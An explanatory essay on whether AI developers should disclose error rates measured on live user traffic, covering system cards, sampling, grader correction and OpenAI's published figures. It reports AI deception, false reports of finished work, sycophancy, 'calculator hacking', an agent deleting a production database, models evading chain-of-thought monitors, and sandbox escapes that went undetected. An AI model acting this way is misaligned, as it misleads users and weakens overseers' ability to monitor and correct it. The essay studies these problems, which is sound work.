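# Should AI developers disclose error rates measured on real user traffic?

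## The proposal and the argument for it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and let people use them through chatbots, coding agents and programming interfaces. The conversations and tasks that users send to these products are called production traffic. A developer can search this traffic for failures and calculate how often its product fails, but people outside the company mostly cannot. Some researchers have therefore proposed that developers publish these failure rates.

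For the most part, developers do not disclose error rates measured on real user traffic, although they already publish long documents full of test results. A test result, a forecast and a rate measured on real users are different things, even when all three are given as percentages for the same model.

### What an error rate counts

An error rate is the share of units in which the output fails a stated test. The unit may be a single factual claim, a reply, a whole conversation or a user. The test is a rule that a grader, either a person or another model, applies to each unit. Changing the unit or the test changes the rate, even though the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main had a rate 26% lower than the older GPT-4o when OpenAI counted factual claims with minor or major errors. When it counted replies with at least one major error,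 the rate was 44% lower.

Most of the errors at issue fall into four kinds:

- A false claim. Someone asks how many days a tenant has to contest an eviction notice, and the chatbot gives the figure for a different state.
- Disallowed content, meaning output that the developer's own policy forbids. A student asks for a cruel message mocking a classmate's religion, and the chatbot writes one.
- A false report of work done. An agent says it has checked all forty invoices in a folder. It opened six.
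- Harm to a vulnerable user. A man who has not slept for four days says the neighbours are signalling to him through their lights, and the chatbot offers to help him decode the signals.

OpenAI uses finer categories than this. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 that the company tracks, including promising to keep working in the background and "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The list places mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance under disallowed content. An error rate based on written policy will therefore miss replies that harm someone in distress without breaking that policy.

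### Five figures that look alike

If a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a common medicine, five different numbers could describe that fault. The values here are invented.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A fixed set of test questions, the same for every model | 6% of 1,000 answers wrong |
| Failure rate on challenging prompts | Prompts picked because earlier models failed on them | 31% of 400 answers wrong |
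| Forecast rate | An estimate, made before release, of the rate in production | 12 wrong doses per 100,000 replies |
| Observed rate | A random sample of real replies after release | 18 wrong doses per 100,000 replies |
| Count of incidents | Cases that reached the press, a database or a regulator | 3 in a year |

All five could be true at once, but only the observed rate measures how often users encountered errors. The 31% and the 18 in 100,000 differ by a factor of about 1,700, partly because the 31% comes from harder prompts and partly because most real conversations have nothing to do with medicine.

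The GPT-5 card reports error rates that were not measured on real user traffic. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, it lists a "hallucination rate" of 40% for the model gpt-5-thinking. This is not the share of ChatGPT answers that are wrong, because the questions are a fixed test set and the model had no web access. The card's "Production Benchmarks" are easier to misread because of their name. They contain conversations that resemble production data, but OpenAI built the set to be difficult because its recent models had nearly perfect scores on the older one. The model o4-mini scored 0.724 there on threatening hate speech, which means that more than a quarter of its replies in that category were unsafe, but the score doesn't measure how often ChatGPT users see threats.

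In the same card, OpenAI also reports measuring sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of merit, in a random sample of replies from early trials on real traffic. Sycophancy was 69% lower in replies to free users and 75% lower in replies to paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These are observed figures, but OpenAI gave only the decreases and left out the actual rates.

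Forecasting error rates before release is a newer practice. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations through an unreleased model, grading the new replies to estimate its error rate, and checking that estimate against production traffic after release.

An individual incident doesn't establish an error rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database. Calculating a rate from that case would also require knowing how many databases such agents had worked on without mishap.

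### From model cards to system cards

The documents in which developers publish test results were much shorter at first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each trained model. Models then usually did one job, and the paper's two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues complained that people discovered systematic errors only after a model was in use, as when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

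A model card was meant to state what a model was and wasn't for and how it performed on tests, with separate results for groups such as older women or people with darker skin. Software developers could use the card to design around the model's weak spots, organisations to decide whether to adopt the model, policymakers to see how it might fail people, and people the model had affected to seek a remedy. None of the card's nine suggested sections was for results gathered after release.

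A system card covers a product in which several models and safeguards work together. GPT-5, for instance, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. Its card covers disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), factual errors, deception and more, usually comparing each model with its predecessor. It also records OpenAI's decision to treat gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry and to switch on extra safeguards. The card is more useful for learning which dangers the developer looked for before release, and what it did about them, than for estimating how often the product will be wrong when a hospital or law firm uses it.

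*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of both kinds of card as uneven. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1 that year.

Timing is a deeper problem, because a card published on release day can draw only on early trials and cannot include an error rate observed in the full release. The product also keeps changing after release. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety metrics, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that it was serving the model described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name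 deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has replaced the underlying model several times. If developers measured the error rate again every few months, it would at least describe the product people were using.

### The argument in four premises

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out much of the case for disclosure in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2023. The argument below also includes points from later work.

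1. Tests before release do not show how often users meet failures.
2. Only the developer sees the traffic that would show it.
3. At the scale of these products, a small rate means a large number of failures.
4. If developers publish the rates, buyers, researchers and regulators can act on them.

Therefore developers should publish them.

The most telling evidence for the claim about tests comes from a developer. In its account of deployment simulation, OpenAI concedes that test prompts may miss whole types of failure, that the people who write them have known failures in mind, and that models can often recognise a test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, adds that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. A fixed set of prompts can still track a change between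 models. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-main scored 0.052 for sycophancy on such a set, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. That is a fall of 64%, close to the falls of 69% and 75% that OpenAI then found on live traffic. But a fixed set does not show how often users encounter the failure.

Developers are almost the only ones who see the traffic. Companies that build applications on a model also receive their own users' data, as do the cloud firms that host it (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). When someone downloads an open model and runs it at home, no company sees the traffic. Outsiders can also use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models generate new answers to about 100,000 of them, and for three of those models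 the failure rates were, on average, within a factor of about three of the rates in production. The errors in these estimates were about 37 times larger for the categories closest to agents' work than for the rest. An outsider can therefore roughly estimate failure rates for ordinary chat, but measuring the accuracy of those estimates required OpenAI's private data.

The scale premise is arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10 of every 100,000 turns, a turn being one message and its reply, and handles a billion turns a day. Then

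1,000,000,000 × (10 ÷ 100,000) = 100,000 failures a day,

or 36.5 million a year, from a product that works 99.99% of the time. Both inputs are hypothetical. Rarer failures add up too. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and at a billion messages a day a behaviour just under that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times daily.

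When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, even a very small percentage of them is a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. The newsletter Platformer calculated that this was 560,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. The figure is not an error rate, because it counts people in apparent distress whatever the chatbot said to them.

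Scale makes the error rate worth knowing, but whether the rate is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are and what the alternative was. The 100,000 failed turns might belong to 100,000 people who each got one wrong date, or to 2,000 people whose long conversations went badly wrong. The count also doesn't show how those people would have fared with a search engine or last year's model.

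The last premise, that people would act on the numbers, has the least evidence behind it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that researchers would learn which safeguards most need work, that educators would teach people to use the tools better, and that regulators could hold companies to their own policies. These are reasonable guesses. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial precedent from social media. EU law requires the largest platforms to report on their content moderation, including error rates, and 19 did so in the first round. X's report disclosed over 2,000 moderators with English as their primary language and at most two for Dutch, Polish or Italian. Publishing this disparity lets anyone see it, which is necessary for acting on it but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

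A confidential report would be enough for regulators. The case for publishing error rates rests on their usefulness to buyers, researchers and the press, and on the worry that a regulator who alone holds the figures may go easy on the industry. Stein and colleagues note that in other industries where governments have promised full confidentiality, commercial activity and public safety have come into conflict.

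### What the proposals ask for

Many people want more information about AI systems in use, through monitoring or incident reporting for example, but far fewer want published error rates. Monitoring means that the developer or someone else watches the system, while incident reporting means that someone passes on the serious cases. A company could monitor diligently and report every serious incident for years, and a buyer would still not know whether one reply in a hundred was wrong or one in ten thousand.

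In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask companies to disclose rates of harmful output. For each category of harmful output, a company would define the category, explain how it detects cases, report how often they occurred during the period, describe its safeguards and enforcement, and analyze how well they work. The categories would include defamation and wrong medical, legal and financial advice. They argue that a small sample of conversations would be enough to estimate these rates. Software could pick out the medical conversations, and an expert would then judge whether the advice was right. For open models, the company running the service would be responsible for reporting.

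Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues also want periodic reports, in a standard format so that readers can compare companies. The reports would follow the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of AI companies led by Stanford researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) revised the indicators, which now cover the amount of usage, the kinds of query, incidents of misuse and how often a company enforces its rules. None of them is an error rate on real traffic, so a company could score 100 out of 100 without publishing one. Few companies score near 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the questions and the companies scored had changed, and usage and impact after release were among the most opaque areas.

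Stein and colleagues address governments. They list data points that officials could start requesting from companies:

- the number of users and total volume of use, with breakdowns by sector and region
- minutes of downtime per month
- what people use applications for, and how far those applications use tools such as web browsers
- anonymised chat logs, with users' consent
- misuse statistics, such as declined requests and closed accounts
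- reports of incidents

Downtime figures measure server failures rather than errors in the model's answers. Misuse statistics describe what users attempted and what the company blocked. The chat logs come closest to providing an error rate, since a researcher with enough of them could calculate one, but people who agree to share their conversations may not be typical users.

In June 2025, a group of academics published advice on regulating the most capable AI models, at the request of California's governor. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, rules requiring companies to publish information about their systems, and a system for reporting adverse events (harms that come to light once a model is in use). Such a system counts incidents, but the report's key principles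 do not include publishing a rate of ordinary failure.

The 2026 proposals take different approaches. Abraham and Bucknall would require that when a system's capabilities shift, its behaviour drifts or a component is replaced, the provider disclose the change or test again. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want information on the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of models that developers use inside their own companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says there is no collection point for the subtle failures that companies regularly discover in their own agents but do not share. Collecting these would capture far more than the dramatic cases, but it would not yield a rate without a record of total use. Sheahan and Carroll, writing on OpenAI's own research blog, suggest that developers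 check public collections of conversations against their private data, which would give outsiders a tested way to make their own estimates. Rao and colleagues record practitioners' calls for guidance on monitoring but do not ask for published rates.

### Four objections

Opponents of publication can first object on privacy grounds. To measure an error rate, people or programs must go through conversations that users believed were private, some of them about illness or debt.

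A second difficulty is that different companies' figures may not be comparable. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues observe that social media platforms each measured in their own way, so readers could not compare their reports. Even one company's figures may not be comparable with its earlier ones, a warning that OpenAI attached to its mental-health estimates, according to Georgetown Law (2025).

A disclosure requirement could also be gamed, because a company that must publish how many failures it finds has a reason to look less hard for them. Stein and colleagues raise this danger about misuse statistics. Steven Adler, who formerly led safety work at OpenAI, has a related worry, quoted by Santa Clara University, that companies will be more willing to publish material that reflects well on them.

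The remaining objection is that disclosure could hurt developers legally and commercially. Expert graders are expensive, particularly across many languages, and rivals may learn from usage data which markets are unserved. Plaintiffs could also cite a published failure rate in a lawsuit, or competitors could cite it in advertising, risks that a developer avoids by publishing nothing.

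## How a failure rate is measured in live conversations

To produce an observed rate, a developer has to define the failure, decide which traffic to count, draw a sample, grade every reply in it, correct for the grader's mistakes and state how uncertain the result is. Each of these steps can change the published number. When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can change it more than a real improvement in the model would.

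### Defining the failure and the traffic

In practice, a failure is defined by the instructions given to a grader. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the technical paper behind OpenAI's simulation method, used a separate grading prompt for each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation. The researchers finalised the prompts in advance and used the same ones throughout.

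A broad definition of failure can include replies that few users would mind. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The new model did worse than its predecessor in one category of deception, omitting citations that its instructions required, but in many of those cases there was no relevant source to cite. A single figure for "deception" combines these replies with false claims to have finished a job.

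The developer then decides which traffic is eligible. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface and the coding agent Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. This left about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers caution that their rates best represent these filtered conversations. If a lawyer uploads a contract and ChatGPT misreads a clause, that error is not in the data. A larger sample would also miss such errors, because it would still exclude conversations with attachments.

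The measured failure rate can also depend on which days are counted. For GPT-5.4, the team committed in advance to counting failures from the 7th to the 21st day after release, so nobody could choose a favorable two weeks afterwards.

### Random samples and targeted searches

Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly, so every eligible user turn had the same chance of selection. The sample can therefore represent all eligible traffic. If 30 of 200,000 turns drawn this way lead to a bad reply, the best estimate for all eligible traffic is 15 bad replies per 100,000 turns.

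Developers also search their traffic for problems, which is different from measuring how often they occur. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT had caused it. One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro and received code that deleted entire rows, erasing all of the user's data. Another waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to do work in the background, which it could not do. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

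That makes the search a good use of reviewers' time, and the judges did not need a list of failures to look for. But it gives no overall rate. Suppose that mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 4% of those contain a violation, against 2% of the rest. The overall rate is

(10% × 4%) + (90% × 2%) = 2.2%.

Checking only the unhappy conversations would give a rate of 4% and miss four-fifths of the violations. Rates of 0.4% and 0.2% would give the same two-to-one ratio. Users also do not get upset about errors they fail to notice, so a tenant who receives the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction may well be satisfied with the conversation.

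Challenging prompts give no overall rate either, as OpenAI notes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### How OpenAI checked its graders

People can read a few hundred replies, but when there are hundreds of thousands, developers use a model to grade them and compare its labels with human labels on a smaller set. OpenAI published such checks for GPT-5, covering a grader of factual claims and a monitor used to detect deception.

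The factual grader, a model with web access, extracted claims from replies and marked the errors. People then judged the same claims independently and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed. This is plausible, since a model with a search tool can check every date in a long answer.

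Still, 75% agreement is weak evidence that the error rate is accurate. Out of 100 claims, the grader and the people disagreed on 25. If one side marked all 25 as false and the other marked them all as true, their error rates would differ by 25 percentage points, but if the disagreements split evenly, the rates would be identical. OpenAI did not publish the split. The people also judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so they did not check any false statements it skipped. Agreement is also a poor measure when errors are rare. If 5% of claims were false, a grader that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time.

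OpenAI tested the deception monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. The monitor flagged 84% of the deceptive conversations (its recall), and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive (its precision). Correcting a rate measured on live traffic also requires the false-positive rate, the share of honest replies that the monitor flags by mistake, which the card does not give.

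### Correcting the flagged rate

Flags come from deceptive replies that the monitor catches and from honest replies that it flags wrongly:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

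OpenAI's monitor flagged about 2.1% of replies from gpt-5-thinking. The table shows what that could mean for 100,000 replies, assuming 84% recall and three different false-positive rates.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Deceptive replies caught | Honest replies flagged | True number of deceptive replies | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,100 | 0 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1,113 | 987 | 1,325 | about 1.3% |
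| 2% | 102 | 1,998 | 122 | about 0.1% |

The same published figure could therefore mean that one reply in 40 is deceptive, or one in 800. Recall matters much less here. With a false-positive rate of 1%, lowering recall from 84% to 70% would raise the estimated true rate only from 1.3% to 1.6%.

Correcting for false flags can also favor the developer. The monitor flagged 4.8% of replies from the older model o3, and the flagged rate fell by 56% from o3 to GPT-5. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies from each model, the true rate fell by 71%, because the false flags added roughly the same amount to both figures and made the improvement look smaller.

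That calculation assumes the monitor works equally well on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of grader checks across models always requires such an assumption. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. If recall were 30% and the false-positive rate 20%, the formula would divide by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate would change the corrected rate by ten points.

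The false-positive rate is also an estimate. Suppose OpenAI had run the monitor on 1,000 replies that people had confirmed to be honest, and it had flagged 10 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts the true rate of deception between 0.4% and 1.9%. Sampling error in a flagged rate of 2.1% is much smaller, about 0.1 percentage points either way in a sample of 100,000 replies. Confirming another 10,000 honest replies would therefore narrow the range much more than grading another million replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method of choosing which cases people should label to narrow that interval.

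### Why precision does not carry over to live traffic

The GPT-5 card omits the monitor's false-positive rate, so a reader might try to estimate the true rate of deception from its precision instead. If 81% of flags are correct and the monitor catches 84% of deception, a 2.1% flag rate seems to imply a true rate of 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%.

This works only if the monitor's precision is the same on live traffic as on the test set, and there is no reason to expect that, because precision depends on how common failures are as well as on the quality of the monitor. If a test set has 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest conversations, a monitor with 84% recall and 81% precision flags 840 of the deceptive ones and about 197 of the honest ones, a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. On 100,000 live replies, of which 1,000 are deceptive, the same monitor again catches 840 but also flags about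 19,500 honest replies, so its precision drops to 4%.

OpenAI's monitor cannot have been that bad on live traffic, because it flagged only 2.1% of replies. Either deceptive conversations made up a much smaller part of the test set, at most about one in ten, or the honest conversations in the test set were harder to judge than ordinary ones. The card does not say which. Developers have good reason to add extra failures to test sets, since a random sample might contain too few to measure recall. Sheahan's test of AI judges, for instance, deliberately included more problem behaviour than production traffic does. But precision measured on such a set cannot be assumed to hold for live traffic.

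A better check uses live replies. Reviewers read a random sample of the replies that the monitor flagged and another of those it passed. If 300 of 500 flagged replies turn out to be deceptive, and so do 4 of 2,000 unflagged ones, the true rate is

(2.1% × 60%) + (97.9% × 0.2%) = about 1.5%.

Measuring a failure rate in live conversations doesn't require a test set, but people have to read users' conversations. Most of the work is in checking the replies that the monitor didn't flag. Reviewers may read thousands of these and find almost no failures, but without checking them, the developer wouldn't know what the monitor misses.

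The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a less laborious method when it looked for models cheating on its tests. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand, and described the resulting rates as lower bounds. Developers could also describe their own figures as lower bounds if they first removed most of the false alarms, which might otherwise push the figures above the true rate.

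### Rare failures

Many serious failures are so rare that a sample may contain none. Finding none still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a failure occurs at rate r, the chance of finding none in n independently sampled turns is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. Finding none in 100,000 such turns therefore rules out rates above about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence.

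The rule assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 84% of failures, the limit rises to about 0.0036%. The rule also assumes that the draws are independent, which they are not if a large part of the sample comes from one user sending the same request repeatedly.

Williams and colleagues needed a higher threshold for GPT-5.4 because they were also looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 turns. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear that often only if it would occur about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, so the threshold was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given about 0.0004% for the same sample. The audit found nothing new, but the threshold depends on the assumption that it would have detected ten cases. The researchers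 could cite only one earlier behaviour as evidence for this, "calculator hacking", which their audit would have caught.

Some failures are far rarer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = about 9.5%,

or roughly one in ten. A developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. And one sighting is a poor measurement. A single case in a million conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000.

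Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy. The developer divides traffic into risky and ordinary parts, samples the risky part more heavily and then weights the results by each part's share of traffic. Suppose a filter picks out 1% of conversations, containing 90% of the one-in-10-million failures. Grading 500,000 conversations from the risky part would turn up four or five failures on average, whereas a uniform sample of a million would probably turn up none. The developer then multiplies the rate in the risky part by 1% to get its contribution to the overall rate.

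If the developer grades 500,000 conversations from the ordinary part and finds no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 1 in 170,000 for the failure rate there, some 60 times the true overall rate. Stratified sampling is thus much better at finding rare failures than at proving that there are few of them. For the rarest and worst failures, a published rate would be little more than an upper limit, so incident reports and deliberate stress tests would be more informative.

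When a failure is moderately rare, people can check every reply that a grader flags. Williams and colleagues publish the rates their graders produced and note that the graders may be imperfect. Their self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, or about 26 in a sample of 700,000. A reviewer could read all 26 in a day and remove the false alarms, but would not find the cases the grader missed among the other 699,974.

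### When graders depend on the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's deception monitor read this text, and Williams and colleagues gave it to their graders for categories such as lying about tools. The chain of thought can be the only evidence of a failure. A log will show whether an agent ran a test it claims to have run, but if a chatbot is unsure of a deadline and states it as fact, the reply looks the same as one given with good reason, and only the chain of thought shows the doubt.

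If models reveal less in their reasoning, the monitor's recall falls, and so does the flagged rate. Suppose that 2.5% of replies are deceptive and the monitor raises no false alarms. At 84% recall, it flags 2.1% of replies. If recall drops to 42%, it flags 1.05%, so the published rate halves even though deceptive replies are as common as before. Applying the correction formula with the old recall would give 1.25%, which is still only half the true rate.

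Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this source of evidence might be fragile. By December 2026, AISI had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind that post, that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

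One of these properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

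OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that auditors need methods that do not rely on reading it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the change to better pretraining, which improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought.

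It is unclear how much this has already distorted measured failure rates. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues also tried grading replies to public WildChat conversations without using the chain of thought. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 3.1 without the chain of thought and 2.5 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Graders could therefore manage reasonably well without it for chatbots of that generation.

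Agents may be harder to grade from their actions alone. AISI tested whether a monitor that saw only actions would catch models escaping from simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to confine them. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in production. The result still suggests that action logs cannot fully replace a record of the model's reasoning.

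A developer that publishes deception rates would have to measure recall, the share of actual deception that gets flagged, again for each new model, using cases confirmed by other means, such as tool logs or users' complaints. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better, but some of the drop could also have come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning, and a count of flags can't distinguish between these two causes.

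## The rates developers have published

OpenAI has published failure rates in its system cards since GPT-5 in August 2025. A few come from live trials, in which some users receive a model's replies before its general release. Others come from a new model's replies to past users' prompts or to challenging prompts. Anthropic has also published figures from real use, in a study of conversations and in an account of technical faults.

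### Factual errors and deception in GPT-5

To measure factual errors, OpenAI ran its models with web browsing on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had a grader check the claims in their replies. The text of the GPT-5 card gives only the percentage improvements, but its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the rates. The last column below is calculated from the others.

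| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

On average, gpt-5-thinking gave 7.2 correct claims per reply, and 4.5% of its claims were wrong, so it made about 0.34 false claims per reply (7.2 × 4.5 ÷ 95.5), or one in every three replies. Only one reply in 21 had a major error. The second figure is much lower because it leaves out minor errors, so it depends heavily on how the grader separates minor errors from major ones.

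OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models before release, on prompts it describes as representative of production conversations, so the figures are closer to a forecast than to the observed rates the chart's title suggests. They also apply to ChatGPT with browsing. OpenAI notes that many requests through its programming interface do not use browsing tools, so a company that builds a product on the model without browsing shouldn't assume the same error rate.

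The card's rates of flagged deception are 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% for o3. OpenAI measured them on conversations representative of production data, using a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. The rates were far higher on tests designed to provoke deception. When OpenAI gave the models coding tasks that they could not complete, gpt-5-thinking was deceptive in 17% of cases and o3 in 47%. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, the rates were 9% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for o3.

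The card's one result from live traffic was the fall in sycophancy, which OpenAI gave without the underlying rates.

### A live trial of GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives a more useful figure from live traffic. Before release, OpenAI let some users try the new model and ran monitors over large samples of the conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Someone who reads 60 replies a week would see about one deceptive reply at the lower rate and four or five at the higher one.

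This is close to an observed rate, because real users received the replies. But a trial before release may not have the same mix of users and tasks as the full product, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations or the monitor's accuracy alongside the result. OpenAI also defines deception broadly, to include sounding more confident in an answer than the model's reasoning supports, as well as lying about what a tool returned and inventing citations.

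Deception seems to have risen sharply in GPT-5.1, to 7.7%, and then fallen again in GPT-5.2. GPT-5's rate was 2.1% in August, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than GPT-5. A customer who assumed that each new model was more honest than the last would have been wrong about GPT-5.1. Some of the rise may have come from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, though OpenAI does not break down the 7.7%.

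On several of OpenAI's harder tests, GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-5.1.

| Deception test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Live trial | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 17.6% | 25.6% |

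OpenAI traced part of the missing-image result to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 gave a number, as instructed, instead of saying that the image was missing. In some of the coding failures, the task did not match the available files and the model tried to build an entire codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this behavior arguably benign.

These results are a good argument for publishing rates from live traffic. A buyer who saw only the last four rows would probably have concluded that GPT-5.2 was the less honest model. But a company that uses the model to read thousands of scanned forms would have missed a serious weakness if it had seen only the first row, because some scans will fail to load and software often requires a bare number.

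OpenAI also uses the label "production traffic" in the card for a cybersecurity test in which GPT-5.2 Thinking followed OpenAI's policy 96.6% of the time and GPT-5.1 Thinking 86.6%. OpenAI describes that data as separate from its training data and pairs it with a synthetic set, so it is probably a test set of security-related requests taken from real use. The share of all ChatGPT replies that break the cybersecurity policy must be far lower than the 3.4% failure rate on this test, because few people ask about hacking.

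### Users in mental distress

In an October 2025 post called *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

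These percentages measure how many people were in distress, not how many replies were bad. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the category, but the post gave no absolute rate for live traffic.

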